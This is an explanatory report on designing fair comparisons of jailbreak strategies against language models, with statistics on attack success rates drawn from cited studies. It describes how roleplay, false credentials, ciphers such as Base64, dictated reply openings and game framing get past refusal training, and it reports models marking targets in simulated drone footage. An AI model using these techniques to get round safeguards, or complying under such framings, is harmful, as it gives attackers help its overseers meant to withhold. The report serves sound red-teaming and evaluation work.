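# Comparing Red-Teaming Strategies on Language Models: Direct Requests, Roleplay, Authority Impersonation and Encoded Payloads

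## Why the same request can be refused in one form and answered in another

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with fraud. But a model that refuses a harmful request put plainly may answer it when the user sets it inside a story, claims a professional reason for asking, or writes it in a cipher. A prompt that gets past the training is called a jailbreak. Developers look for these gaps by red-teaming, which *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) describes as using human experts or language models to probe a system for unsafe behaviour.

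In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave five models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 period 370 harmful requests, each in five wordings: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect question. Depending on the model, between 5 and 13% of the requests drew a safe reply in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one of the others. Because a model can also reply differently to the same words on different occasions, the researchers sent the original wording to two of the models five times, with randomness set to its minimum. No request changed from a safe reply to an unsafe one, so the wording, not chance, made the difference. No single wording was the most dangerous for every model, and some wordings made certain models safer.

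### How developers train a model to refuse

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. Some of that text is harmful, and pretraining does not teach the model to withhold it, so the model learns to refuse only in later training.

Training a model to refuse usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect pairs of prompts and replies, and adjust the network so that it gives a higher probability to each word of the target reply, given the prompt and the words before it. Most pairs show ordinary helpful answers, but some match a harmful prompt with a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that including refusals in about 5% of the pairs is often enough to get safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts.

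The next stage is reinforcement learning. People, or other language models, rate the model's replies, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model towards replies that the reward model scores highly. The process varies between laboratories. In deliberative alignment, OpenAI fine-tunes on replies whose reasoning cites a written safety policy, and then uses a reward model that has access to the policy. Developers still use ratings. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, lists preference data among the texts used in reinforcement learning.

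The target of the training has also changed somewhat. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the traditional target as a refusal boundary, where the model should comply fully or refuse outright depending on the user's intent. They argue that this boundary is brittle when the prompt obscures the intent. OpenAI's announcement of the same name gives the example of someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The same words could come from someone planning a holiday party or someone building explosives. OpenAI has therefore trained its models, from GPT-5 onwards, to give the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits, which is sometimes a partial one.

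The model learns whatever regularity in the training examples best predicts a refusal, which may be superficial, rather than a rule to refuse harmful requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found that training on the stock phrases that usually open refusals made models rely on risky-looking words, so that they confused a question about where to shoot a good photo with one about shooting a person. Training on the explanations alone reduced these false refusals (refusals of harmless requests) at a comparable level of safety. The training method also matters. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three methods on three small models and found that each changed how the model computes a refusal internally. No method met all three of their criteria, which were that refusal be spread across many components, cause no loss of general ability and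 remain correctable by small edits.

### Strategy and harm category

A harmful prompt has two properties that are easy to confuse: the harm, which is what the user would get if the model answered, and the strategy, which is how the user presents the request. Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023), in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, call these dimensions orthogonal because an attacker can pursue the same harm with different strategies and use the same strategy for different harms. The base request is the harmful request before the user applies a strategy to it.

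One base request can take four forms. As a harmless example, suppose a publisher runs a chatbot to promote a detective novel and has trained it never to name the murderer. The base request is for the murderer's name.

- **Direct request:** a reader simply asks who did it.
- **Roleplay:** the reader asks the chatbot to speak as the detective, long retired, telling an old friend how the case ended.
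- **Authority impersonation:** the reader claims to be the novel's copy-editor, who needs the name in order to check the proofs.
- **Encoded payload:** the reader writes the question in a simple cipher.

Finer divisions are possible, and Giarrusso and colleagues sort jailbreaks into seven families, but these four cover most of what a first test needs.

Harm category has a large effect of its own. In one test within the evaluation suite *aiXamine* (2026), Grok 3 scored above 90 in two safety categories and below 70 in three others. If a red-teamer tries roleplay on requests about fraud and ciphers on requests about weapons, and the ciphers do better, she cannot tell whether the cipher or the subject was responsible. A comparison of strategies therefore has to test each one on the same base requests.

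### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) give the best-known account of why changing a request's form can defeat refusal in *Jailbroken*. They proposed two failure modes of safety training, used them to design new attacks, and tested 30 prompting methods, including an unaltered control, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. Their main set contained 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming work. They labeled each reply by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. GPT-4 answered one of the 32 unaltered requests, and Claude v1.3 answered none.

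*Competing objectives* arise because developers train one network to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. Usually a single reply can satisfy all three goals. An attacker looks for a prompt where the safe reply serves the other two goals poorly.

In one of the paper's attacks, the user dictates a cheerful opening for the reply. The instruction is harmless, and training penalises refusing harmless instructions, so the model uses the opening. A refusal is then very unlikely, because few texts in the pretraining data begin that way and turn into a refusal. GPT-4 answered 22% of the requests under this attack. When the researchers replaced the dictated opening with a plain greeting, the rate fell to 6%. Another attack forbade the usual vocabulary of refusal, and GPT-4 answered 25% of the requests. When the rules were reversed to encourage apologies, it answered none. The numbers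 are small (22% of 32 requests is seven), but the controls are well chosen. They keep an added instruction in the prompt but change its content, and the effect mostly disappears.

Wei and colleagues doubt that larger models will solve this problem, because they think it comes from the training objective. Their example is InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 builds on. Its objective rewards good ratings, but it also penalizes moving too far from the original model's word probabilities (measured by KL divergence) and rewards predicting pretraining text. Safety is therefore traded off against these other two goals even during safety training.

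*Mismatched generalization* arises because pretraining data are far larger and more varied than safety training data, so a model acquires abilities for which it has never seen an example of refusal. The paper's clearest case is Base64, a standard encoding that represents arbitrary data as ordinary characters. Large models learn it from web text, but the paper conjectures that safety training data contain nothing so unnatural. When given requests in Base64 and asked to reply in Base64, GPT-4 answered 34% and Claude v1.3 answered 38%. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear. It was safer here than the more capable GPT-4 because it could not read the encoding well enough to give harmful answers.

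These rates describe models from early 2023 and are not a reliable guide to how a system in service in late 2026 would respond. The two explanations have lasted better, but they are still hypotheses. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm them only indirectly, because the companies do not open their models to inspection, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called them a "prominent hypothesis" about failures that researchers do not understand well.

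*Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence for mismatched generalization because the researchers controlled the training data themselves. They fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with no refusal training: one with no safety examples, one with safety examples only in the imperative ("write a ..."), and one with safety examples in a mixture of grammatical forms. They sent each version harmful requests in several forms and counted a request as answered if at least one of ten tries produced harmful content.

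| Safety examples in training | Imperative requests answered | Conditional requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 90% |
| Imperative only | 0% | 85% |
| Mixed forms | 23% | 8% |

The imperative examples worked perfectly on imperatives but had little effect on conditional sentences with the same meaning. Mixed examples closed most of the gap but worked less well on imperatives, perhaps because each form now had fewer examples. Three public collections of post-training data also favor imperatives, which made up between 59 and 87% of the prompts that Klerings and colleagues classified, depending on the collection and the training stage. All 16 finished models they tested were weakest against conditional sentences.

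To test whether the models had failed to represent the harm, the same researchers trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests by the model's internal activity. It was right about 70% of the time, regardless of the request's grammar. This modest accuracy tentatively suggests that the models contained information about the harm but that it did not lead them to refuse.

### What the two failure modes predict for the four strategies

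Both failure modes predict that direct requests will rarely succeed, because such requests look much like the refusal examples and nothing in the prompt conflicts with refusing. However, the grammar experiment suggests that even a plain request may fall outside what the safety data cover if its sentence form is unusual.

Roleplay is mainly a case of competing objectives, because the user asks the model to stay in character and a refusal breaks character. If so, stronger instructions about the character should succeed more often, and a story without such instructions should succeed less often. Wei and colleagues tested four roleplay prompts that were then popular online. Against GPT-4, three of them got answers to between 50 and 75% of the requests, and the fourth got none. Against Claude v1.3, three scored zero and one scored 9% (the paper's prose gives zero for all four, but its table does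 not). Wei and colleagues took this as a sign that Anthropic had trained specifically against harmful roleplay. Yet for each of the 32 requests, some other attack in the set succeeded against Claude. Claude also refused a harmless control question in the same roleplay frames, which looks like a learned reaction to the frame. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Refusing Intent, Not Form* that a developer who adds disguised harmful requests to the training data, without harmless requests in the same disguise, may teach the model to treat the disguise as the reason to refuse.

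Authority impersonation fits the two failure modes less neatly. Wei and colleagues did not test a plain claim of professional standing, so any prediction extends their account. Competing objectives would apply if training to be helpful has more influence once the user seems entitled to an answer. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* gives a similar case, in which a harmful request is presented as an educational inquiry. But a credential is also evidence about intent. Where the right answer depends on who is asking, as with the firework, a model that gives weight to a false claim may be working as its developers intended, and neither failure mode describes that well.

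If mismatched generalization is the cause, the success rate of encoded payloads should rise as models learn to decode them, and may later fall. A model that cannot decode the message gives no useful answer, while one that can decode it but has seen no refusals in that form answers. If developers then extend safety training to encoded text, the success rate should drop again, at least for the encodings they covered. A low success rate can therefore result from either an inability to decode the payload or effective safety training.

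A single prompt can exploit both failure modes. The strongest attack in *Jailbroken* combined an encoding with instructions about how to reply, and it succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude v1.3. A strategy's success rate therefore suggests which failure mode caused it but doesn't prove it.

### Two models with the same average

Testers usually report such results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which a judge finds that the model gave the harmful content. The judge can be a person, a program or another model. A strategy breakdown is a table that lists the ASR for each strategy. The figures below are invented, for a tester who tried the same base requests equally often with each strategy.

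| | Direct request | Roleplay | Authority impersonation | Encoded payload | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0% | 1% | 38% | 1% | 10% |
| Model B | 9% | 11% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A tester who published only the last column would make the two models look equal, and her readers would not see how they differ.

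## Designing a fair comparison

The tester in that example tried every strategy on the same base requests, the same number of times, which lets a reader compare her columns. Many published comparisons break one of these conditions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out when it makes sense to compare two ASRs.

They start from the difference between an estimate and the quantity it estimates, and illustrate it with a drug trial. Suppose 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. If the first figure counts survivors after two years and the second after three, the comparison is worthless however many patients took part, because the figures estimate different quantities. An ASR likewise estimates the probability that a certain kind of attack, under certain conditions, gets a harmful answer to a request drawn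 from a certain set.

To define that probability precisely, the tester writes a threat model with three parts. The success criteria state which replies count as harmful. The distribution of goals is the population of base requests that the test set is meant to represent, such as all requests that a company's usage policy forbids. The attack conditions state what the attacker knows and may do, including how many attempts she may make. The tester also needs a rule for combining the results of several attempts at the same request into one verdict.

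Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for any comparison. *Conceptual coherence* means that the two probabilities would be worth comparing even if the tester knew them exactly. The two-year and three-year survival rates fail this requirement. *Measurement validity* means that the test measures those probabilities, so the requests must represent the intended population and the judge must apply the success criteria correctly. A judge that makes more mistakes on one strategy's replies than on another's can make two equally successful strategies appear to differ.

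### The base requests

The first step is to choose the harmful requests and check that they are actually harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had written for a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. Each request was supposed to violate the usage policies of major AI companies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and several asked only whether the model *could* do something forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably violate it in seven and clearly not violate it in two. In Chu and colleagues' study, the models answered between 31% and 52% of the requests without a jailbreak, and some of those answers were probably harmless.

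Harmless requests also distort a comparison of strategies. If the model will answer a request in any form, the request counts as a success for every strategy and shows no difference between them. For each request, the tester should therefore write down which rule a full answer would break, and drop the request if she can't name one.

An evaluator should choose the test requests before seeing any results. If she keeps only the requests that the model refused once when asked directly, the success rate for direct requests will be zero by construction. Because a model that refuses once may answer the next time, some of the other strategies' apparent successes will be requests that the model would have answered on a second direct attempt.

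Duplicates also matter, because two near-identical requests count the same weakness twice. If the test set is public, a developer may have included it in a model's training data, and a low ASR may then show only that the model was trained on those requests.

Even a good set of requests is better for comparing strategies than for comparing harm categories. Nobody has calibrated the difficulty of requests across categories, so the fraud requests may be easier to refuse than the hate-speech ones. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in another.

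### Strategies and variants

Next, the tester needs to define each strategy clearly enough that two people would label the same prompt the same way. Take the chatbot that must not name the murderer. A reader asks it to play a police archivist whose superior has authorized the release of the file. This prompt combines roleplay with an appeal to authority. The simplest rule is that each strategy adds one feature to the direct request, and any combination gets its own row.

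A single prompt represents a strategy poorly, because paraphrasing it can be enough to change a model's reply from safe to unsafe. A low success rate for one roleplay prompt may therefore reflect its wording rather than roleplay itself. A fairer comparison uses several variants of each strategy, preferably written by different people, and applies every variant to every base request.

The tester then has to choose how to combine the variants' results. Suppose three roleplay variants each get answers to a different 10 of the same 100 requests. The average and best scores are both 10%, but 30% of the requests get an answer from at least one variant. The average describes a typical prompt of this kind, and the 30% describes what someone with all three prompts could get. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers use the label "Top-1" for both the best-variant figure and the at-least-one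 figure, which makes published tables hard to compare.

Each variant also counts as an attempt, so a tester who tries five roleplay variants should compare them with five paraphrases of the direct request. If she wants to report the best variant, she should pick it using half of the requests and measure it on the other half, because the highest score on any particular set is partly due to luck.

### Matched controls

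An attack prompt usually differs from the direct request in several ways. The reader who claims to be the novel's copy-editor also writes a longer, more polite message and gives a reason for asking. If the chatbot gives her the name, any of these differences could be the cause.

A matched control is a prompt that matches the attack in length, tone and context but lacks only the feature under test. For the copy-editor, it could be an equally long and polite message from someone who says she has read all the author's books and wants the name to settle an argument. Like the copy-editor, she gives a reason, but hers doesn't entitle her to the answer. For roleplay, the control could tell the same story about the retired detective without asking the chatbot to speak as him. For a cipher, it could keep any instructions about the format of the reply but ask the question in plain words.

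In an invented example, the direct request succeeds 4% of the time, the control 12% and the authority claim 15%. Without the control, a tester would attribute the full increase of 11 percentage points to the claim. With it, she would attribute 8 of those points to the packaging and only 3 to the claim. The fix would also differ, because training the model to doubt credentials would leave most of the problem in place.

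The controls in *Jailbroken*, such as the plain greeting, worked this way. A persuasion experiment at the Wharton School did something similar for claims of authority. But many comparisons of jailbreaks use only the unaltered request as a baseline, and often give it fewer attempts than the attack.

### One attempt against many

Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so every repetition of a prompt is another chance to get an answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *K* attempts is

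1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With a success rate of *p* = 2% per attempt and *K* = 50 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%. A table could therefore list two equally effective strategies at 2% and 64% if one had a single attempt and the other had 50.

Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 89% for their own method on Llama 2 13B Chat and 31% for a rival. Their method drew 392 replies to each request, eight under each of 49 sampling settings, and a scoring program picked the most harmful-looking one for the judge. The rival method optimized the prompt and then drew one reply. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a 1% chance of success per reply becomes a 98% chance of at least one success over 392 replies. The two reported rates estimate different probabilities, so they can't show which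 method is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repetition alone, using the 160 requests from the study by Chu and colleagues. That study had allowed each jailbreak about 50 attempts but the unaltered requests only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unaltered request to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, and the judge found at least one success for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the single-attempt baseline for this model was 31%. The best of the 17 jailbreaks reached 88%, about the same as repetition alone, and most of the others stayed below 60%.

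The 83% figure needs some caution. The researchers used a different judge from the original study and set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to 2.0, twice the highest value Huang and colleagues had tried. Some of the requests were also harmless. The figure is good evidence that giving the baseline only one attempt is unfair to it, but little evidence of how dangerous the model was.

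Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar experiment at a more ordinary temperature. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat at 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Their model judge found no successes with one reply per request, but with 100 replies it found at least one success for half of the requests. An informal check by hand put that figure at about 42%. They recommend comparing any attack with two baselines: the unaltered request sent once, and the unaltered request sent as many times as the attack, with the same settings.

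### Why attempts are often not independent

The 64% in the calculation above assumes that every request has the same 2% chance. In practice some requests are much easier than others, and the same average can hide very different situations:

| How a 2% average arises | Requests answered at least once in 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every request has a 2% chance | 64% |
| One request in five has a 10% chance, the rest none | 20% |
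| One request in fifty always succeeds, the rest never | 2% |

If the tester pools all her attempts into one rate and puts it in the formula, she gets the first row, which is the highest value possible for that average. Ten failures on a request are a sign that it is one of the hard ones, so the eleventh attempt's chance of success is lower than the pooled rate.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) model this variation directly in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume the chance of success per attempt varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. For a large number of attempts *N*, the ASR is then approximately 1 − *C* · *N*^(−*α*), where *C* and *α* depend on the shape of the curve. A larger *α* means the ASR approaches 1 faster as *N* grows.

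Researchers used 100 attempts on each of 159 requests to predict the attack success rate (ASR) at 1,000 attempts for 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. Their average error was 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the formula for independent attempts, had an average error of 12 points because it handles rare successes badly. A request with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has about a 61% chance of showing no success in 100 attempts. The simpler method then predicts that it will never succeed, although it almost certainly will within 1,000 attempts.

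Because attacks differ in this spread, their ranking can depend on the number of attempts, and a comparison based on single attempts can misrank them for an attacker who makes many. Feng and colleagues tested two attacks against GPT-4.1-mini: random changes to the letters of a prompt, and a model trained to write adversarial endings. The trained model did better with one attempt, but the random changes were ahead by 15. At 1,000 attempts, with the same judge, the random changes reached 93% and the trained model 75%.

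Attempts also aren't independent when they are effectively copies of each other. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test in which each request had only one encoded version and the model ran at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. The hundred attempts differed only because of small irregularities in how the server grouped its computations. The paper recommends counting the distinct replies to each request, taking the median across requests and dividing it by the number of attempts per request. A value near 1 means the replies differ, while a value near 0 means the tester has mostly recorded the same reply.

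Adaptive attacks break the assumption by design, because they change in response to the model's refusals and each attempt depends on the ones before. Static attacks are fixed in advance. Nguyen and colleagues compared an adaptive method, which repeatedly rewrites the request, with a static one, which places it inside nested science-fiction scenes. On Vicuna-7B, an older open model, rewriting had a success rate of 64% and the story 32% when rewriting could run five searches of up to five rounds each and the story had one reply. When they cut rewriting to one search and gave the story five replies, the story's success rate was 66% and rewriting's was 16%. They changed both the number of replies and the structure of the search, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. They also didn't repeat it to see how much the figures vary by chance.

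A comparison of strategies should give each one the same number of replies, the same number of user turns and the same stopping rule. A roleplay that builds up over four messages gives the model four chances to comply, so if the direct request gets only one message, part of the roleplay's advantage may come from persistence. The tester can add neutral follow-ups to the direct request, or keep every strategy to a single turn. Even then, the effort may be unequal because some attacks use a second model to write their prompts, and the tester should report that extra effort separately.

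Storing every reply, rather than stopping at the first success, also lets the tester calculate the chance of success for any smaller number of attempts and publish a curve instead of a single point. For example, if 2 of 100 stored replies to a request are harmful, the chance that a random 10 of them include at least one is 1 − (90/100 × 89/99), or about 19%. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that much of the rise in measured success came between small and moderate numbers of replies, so even a moderate number per request is informative.

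### The model's settings

The last design decision is how to sample from the model. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 13B Chat under 49 sampling settings, drawing 49 replies to each request per setting. The single-attempt attack success rate (ASR) stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature.

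Extra randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on any one attempt. But it also raised others from almost no chance of success to a small one, which adds up over 49 attempts. So if a tester runs roleplay and ciphers at different temperatures, the comparison may be barely distorted with one attempt per request but heavily distorted with fifty.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't fully solve this. It makes runs easier to repeat, but it hides the variation real users see, and some variation can remain. Chouldechova and colleagues saw slightly different replies even under a setting that should always have picked the most probable word. A sensible compromise is to test at the temperature the service uses and add a run at zero as a check.

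The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the maximum reply length and the exact model version also have to stay the same for every strategy. With a commercial service, the tester should mix the strategies in random order rather than run them one after another, so that if the company changes the model during testing, the change affects all the strategies equally.

### The Sapienza challenge

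A large red-teaming exercise at Sapienza University of Rome shows how much depends on these decisions. Giarrusso and colleagues gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack Minerva-7B-instruct, a small model trained on Italian and English. The nine tasks included eliciting bias, obtaining harmful information and extracting a secret word. The students produced 1,364 dialogues, with about three adversarial prompts in each, and 185 of the dialogues succeeded. The researchers labeled every dialogue by hand with the techniques it contained. The intervals in the last column were calculated for this report from the study's counts.

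| Family | Dialogues | Successes | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic attacks | 51 | 12 | 23.5% | 14.0–36.8% |
| Data poisoning | 198 | 34 | 17.2% | 12.6–23.0% |
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 105 | 15.1% | 12.6–17.9% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% | 10.6–19.3% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 38 | 13.1% | 9.7–17.5% |
| Goal conflict | 624 | 74 | 11.9% | 9.6–14.6% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11 | 11.0% | 6.3–18.6% |
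| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% | 5.5–15.3% |
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% | 3.1–12.6% |

Seven of the rows are the families in the study's taxonomy. "Automatic attacks" covers trigger phrases that other researchers had found by computer search, and "no technique" corresponds to the direct request. "Data poisoning" here means steering the model through the conversation, for example by escalating gradually, not tampering with its training data.

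The names do not exactly match the four strategies. "Impersonation" means the model plays a part, so it belongs with roleplay. Authority impersonation is split between two rows, because a user who claims to be an administrator falls under privilege escalation and one who cites an expert falls under persuasion. The encoding family includes misspellings, paraphrases and rare languages as well as ciphers.

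Most dialogues also carry more than one label. The table's rows add up to 2,457 dialogues and 330 successes, though there were only 1,364 dialogues and 185 successes. For example, "Do Anything Now" prompts, which tell the model to play an AI without rules, combine fiction with goal conflict. When one succeeds, it is counted in both rows, so the table can't show which strategy was responsible.

The students also chose their own techniques. One task, getting the model to break an arbitrary restriction, had a success rate of 48%, so any family of techniques that students happened to use often on that task will look stronger than it is. The only target was a single small model, so we can't tell whether the ranking of techniques would hold on other models. The challenge was a good way to collect varied attacks and build a taxonomy, but it wasn't designed as a controlled comparison of strategies.

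### Confidence intervals

Even without these problems, several of the differences in the table would be too small to trust. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate, and the method for calculating it captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The simplest method works badly for rates near zero: no successes in 50 attempts would give an interval of exactly zero width. Wilson's method avoids this, and for the same result gives a range from 0 to about 7%. For *k* successes in *n* attempts, with *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, the interval is

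[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For encoding, *k* is 13 and *n* is 139. The interval is centered at 10.4% with a half-width of 4.9 points, so it runs from about 5.5% to 15.3%. With no technique, 7 successes in 110 give an interval of about 3.1% to 12.6%. The two intervals overlap for most of their length.

Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is real, so it is safer to calculate an interval for the difference itself. Encoding beat the plain request by 3.0 points, with an interval from roughly 4 points worse to 10 points better, so encoding may have no effect on this model, or even a slightly negative one. The 8.7-point gap between fiction and no technique is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although the choice of tasks could explain part of it.

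These intervals understate the true uncertainty. The formula treats every dialogue as independent, but 48 students produced all of them, and dialogues by the same student are likely to resemble each other.

### How many base requests to use

The same reasoning gives a rough sample size. Suppose the direct request has a true ASR of 5%, another strategy has 10%, and the tester wants to tell them apart. If she tries each strategy on *n* separate requests, the standard error of the difference (its typical random variation) is

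√( (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / *n* ) = √( 0.1375 / *n* )

By the usual standard, she will report a difference if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. She would also like to find it in at least 80% of such tests, which requires the true difference to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. So 0.05 must equal 2.8 standard errors, and

*n* = 0.1375 × (2.8 / 0.05)² ≈ 430

That is about 430 requests for each strategy, three times as many as the encoding row contains. Detecting a difference half as large would take roughly four times as many requests.

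Using the same base requests for every strategy can reduce the number of requests needed. The reduction depends on how often two strategies produce different results on the same request. If the second strategy succeeds on every request that works when made directly, plus another 5% of the requests, about 150 requests are enough. If success with one strategy is independent of success with the other, the comparison still needs about 430. Real cases probably fall somewhere between, because a request that succeeds when made directly will often succeed with another strategy too.

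Repeating a request adds less information than testing a new one, because replies to the same request tend to be correlated. The usual correction divides the number of replies by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of replies per request and *ρ* is the correlation between replies to the same request. With 50 requests, ten replies to each and a correlation of 0.5, the 500 replies carry about as much information on the average ASR as 91 independent ones.

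Finally, comparing four strategies in pairs takes six comparisons, which pushes the chance of at least one false alarm well above 5%. Dividing the 5% threshold by six keeps that chance at or below 5%, but raises the required sample size from 430 to about 670. A tester who can't run that many should decide in advance which one or two comparisons matter most, and treat the rest as suggestions for the next test.

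## Direct requests: the baseline for every other strategy

Testers use direct requests to measure how often a model gives harmful content to someone who has made no effort to get round its training. They also need this rate to judge how much another strategy adds. Suppose roleplay gets answers to 30% of a set of harmful requests. If direct requests get answers to 2%, the fiction accounts for most of roleplay's success. If the direct rate is also 30%, the fiction added nothing, and the developer should find out why the model answers the plain requests. If the direct rate is 45%, the fiction made the model more cautious.

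The success rate of direct requests depends on the requests and the judge as well as the model, so a tester has to measure it in the same test as the other strategies and can't take it from another study or the developer's report.

### Lift in points and as a ratio

Lift over baseline is the change in ASR when a strategy replaces the direct request. A tester can subtract the direct request's ASR from the strategy's ASR to get the lift in percentage points, or divide the strategy's ASR by the direct request's ASR to get it as a ratio.

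MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, reports lift in percentage points and calls it the "Resilience Gap". For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first directly and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The benchmark gives the gap as "7.57%", which could be misread as a relative increase. The gap is 7.57 percentage points, and the relative increase is 68%.

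The three smaller models had a mean lift of about 21 points, so if that average weights all eight models equally, the five larger ones must have averaged about zero.

For one model and one set of requests, points and ratio always rank strategies in the same order, because every strategy has the same baseline. They can disagree when the baselines differ, for example because researchers tested the strategies on different requests or different models, or because each strategy has its own matched control. Here is an invented case:

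| | Direct request | With the strategy | Lift in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay, tried on weapons requests | 1% | 9% | 8 | 9 |
| Authority impersonation, tried on requests about medicines | 20% | 50% | 30 | 2.5 |

Roleplay increases the rate of harmful answers by a much larger ratio than authority impersonation does, but by far fewer percentage points. In 1,000 attempts, roleplay would produce 80 more harmful answers than direct requests, while authority impersonation would produce 300 more. The percentage-point increase is therefore the better guide to how much additional harm a strategy makes available. Neither measure allows a fair comparison of the two strategies, because they were tested on different requests.

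The baseline also limits how high the ratio can go. A model that answers 20% of direct requests can't show a ratio above 5, while one that answers 1% can reach 100. This makes models that are better at refusing direct requests look worse. IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* describes tests from November 2026 in which the evaluation firm Vals asked models to mark military targets in simulated drone footage. GPT-6 Astra marked at least one target in 6% of its replies under ordinary instructions and in 92% when the researchers called the scene a video game. Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 36% to 82%. The ratios are about 15 and 2.3, which makes the game framing's effect on Claude look small even though it added 46 percentage points.

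In another Vals test, Claude Opus 5.5 marked a school in a satellite image as a potential target in 22 of 32 trials without the game framing and 23 of 32 with it. The lift is negligible, but a tester who reports only lift would miss that the model failed in about 70% of trials either way.

Ratios are also unstable when the baseline is small. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) tested a model trained to rewrite harmful requests as stories, using 200 requests from the public AdvBench collection. Direct requests succeeded 1.5% of the time and the rewritten ones 81%, which the paper reports as a 54-fold improvement. But 1.5% of 200 is three requests, and one more direct success would have lowered the ratio to about 40. The 95% interval for three successes in 200 runs from about 0.5% to 4.3%, so the ratio could plausibly be from 19 to nearly 160, even if the 81% were exact. The lift in percentage points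 would stay between about 77 and 80.

The same table lists a 45.2% success rate for human-written attacks and calls it a 30-fold improvement. A single attempt at each of 200 requests can't produce that rate, because it would require 90.4 successes. The figure probably comes from a different number of attempts or requests. If so, the direct-request rate is not the proper baseline for it.

The safest practice is to report both success rates with their counts, give the lift in percentage points, and add a ratio only if the direct request succeeded often enough to make it stable. The ratio is undefined if the direct request never succeeded.

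### When the lift is negative

Three of the five larger models in the MLCommons benchmark gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to direct requests. Maple and colleagues list several possible reasons. The models may be robust, or they may have failed to understand the rewritten prompts. The judge or the sampling settings may have affected the result. The models may also have refused because they recognized the form of a jailbreak, regardless of what the prompt asked for. A tester could check this by putting harmless requests in the same form.

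A negative lift can also hide new failures, because lift is a net figure. Suppose a model answers 30 of 200 requests when they are made directly and 24 when they are in a cipher. The lift is −3 points. If the model refused 12 of those 24 when they were made directly, the cipher has still given an attacker 12 new answers. A tester who has used the same base requests for every strategy can count these cases, and should report them next to the lift.

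### Kimi K3.1 Pro: a baseline near zero

In November 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, published *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026). The researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests, but it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests when the researchers used a single attack that stayed the same for every request.

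The 0.3% shows that the model normally refuses these requests, so the 99.4% can't be the result of a mild request set. The 99.4% also shows that the model was able to answer the requests it refused when asked directly. A tester who had tried only direct requests would have concluded that the model was very safe in these areas.

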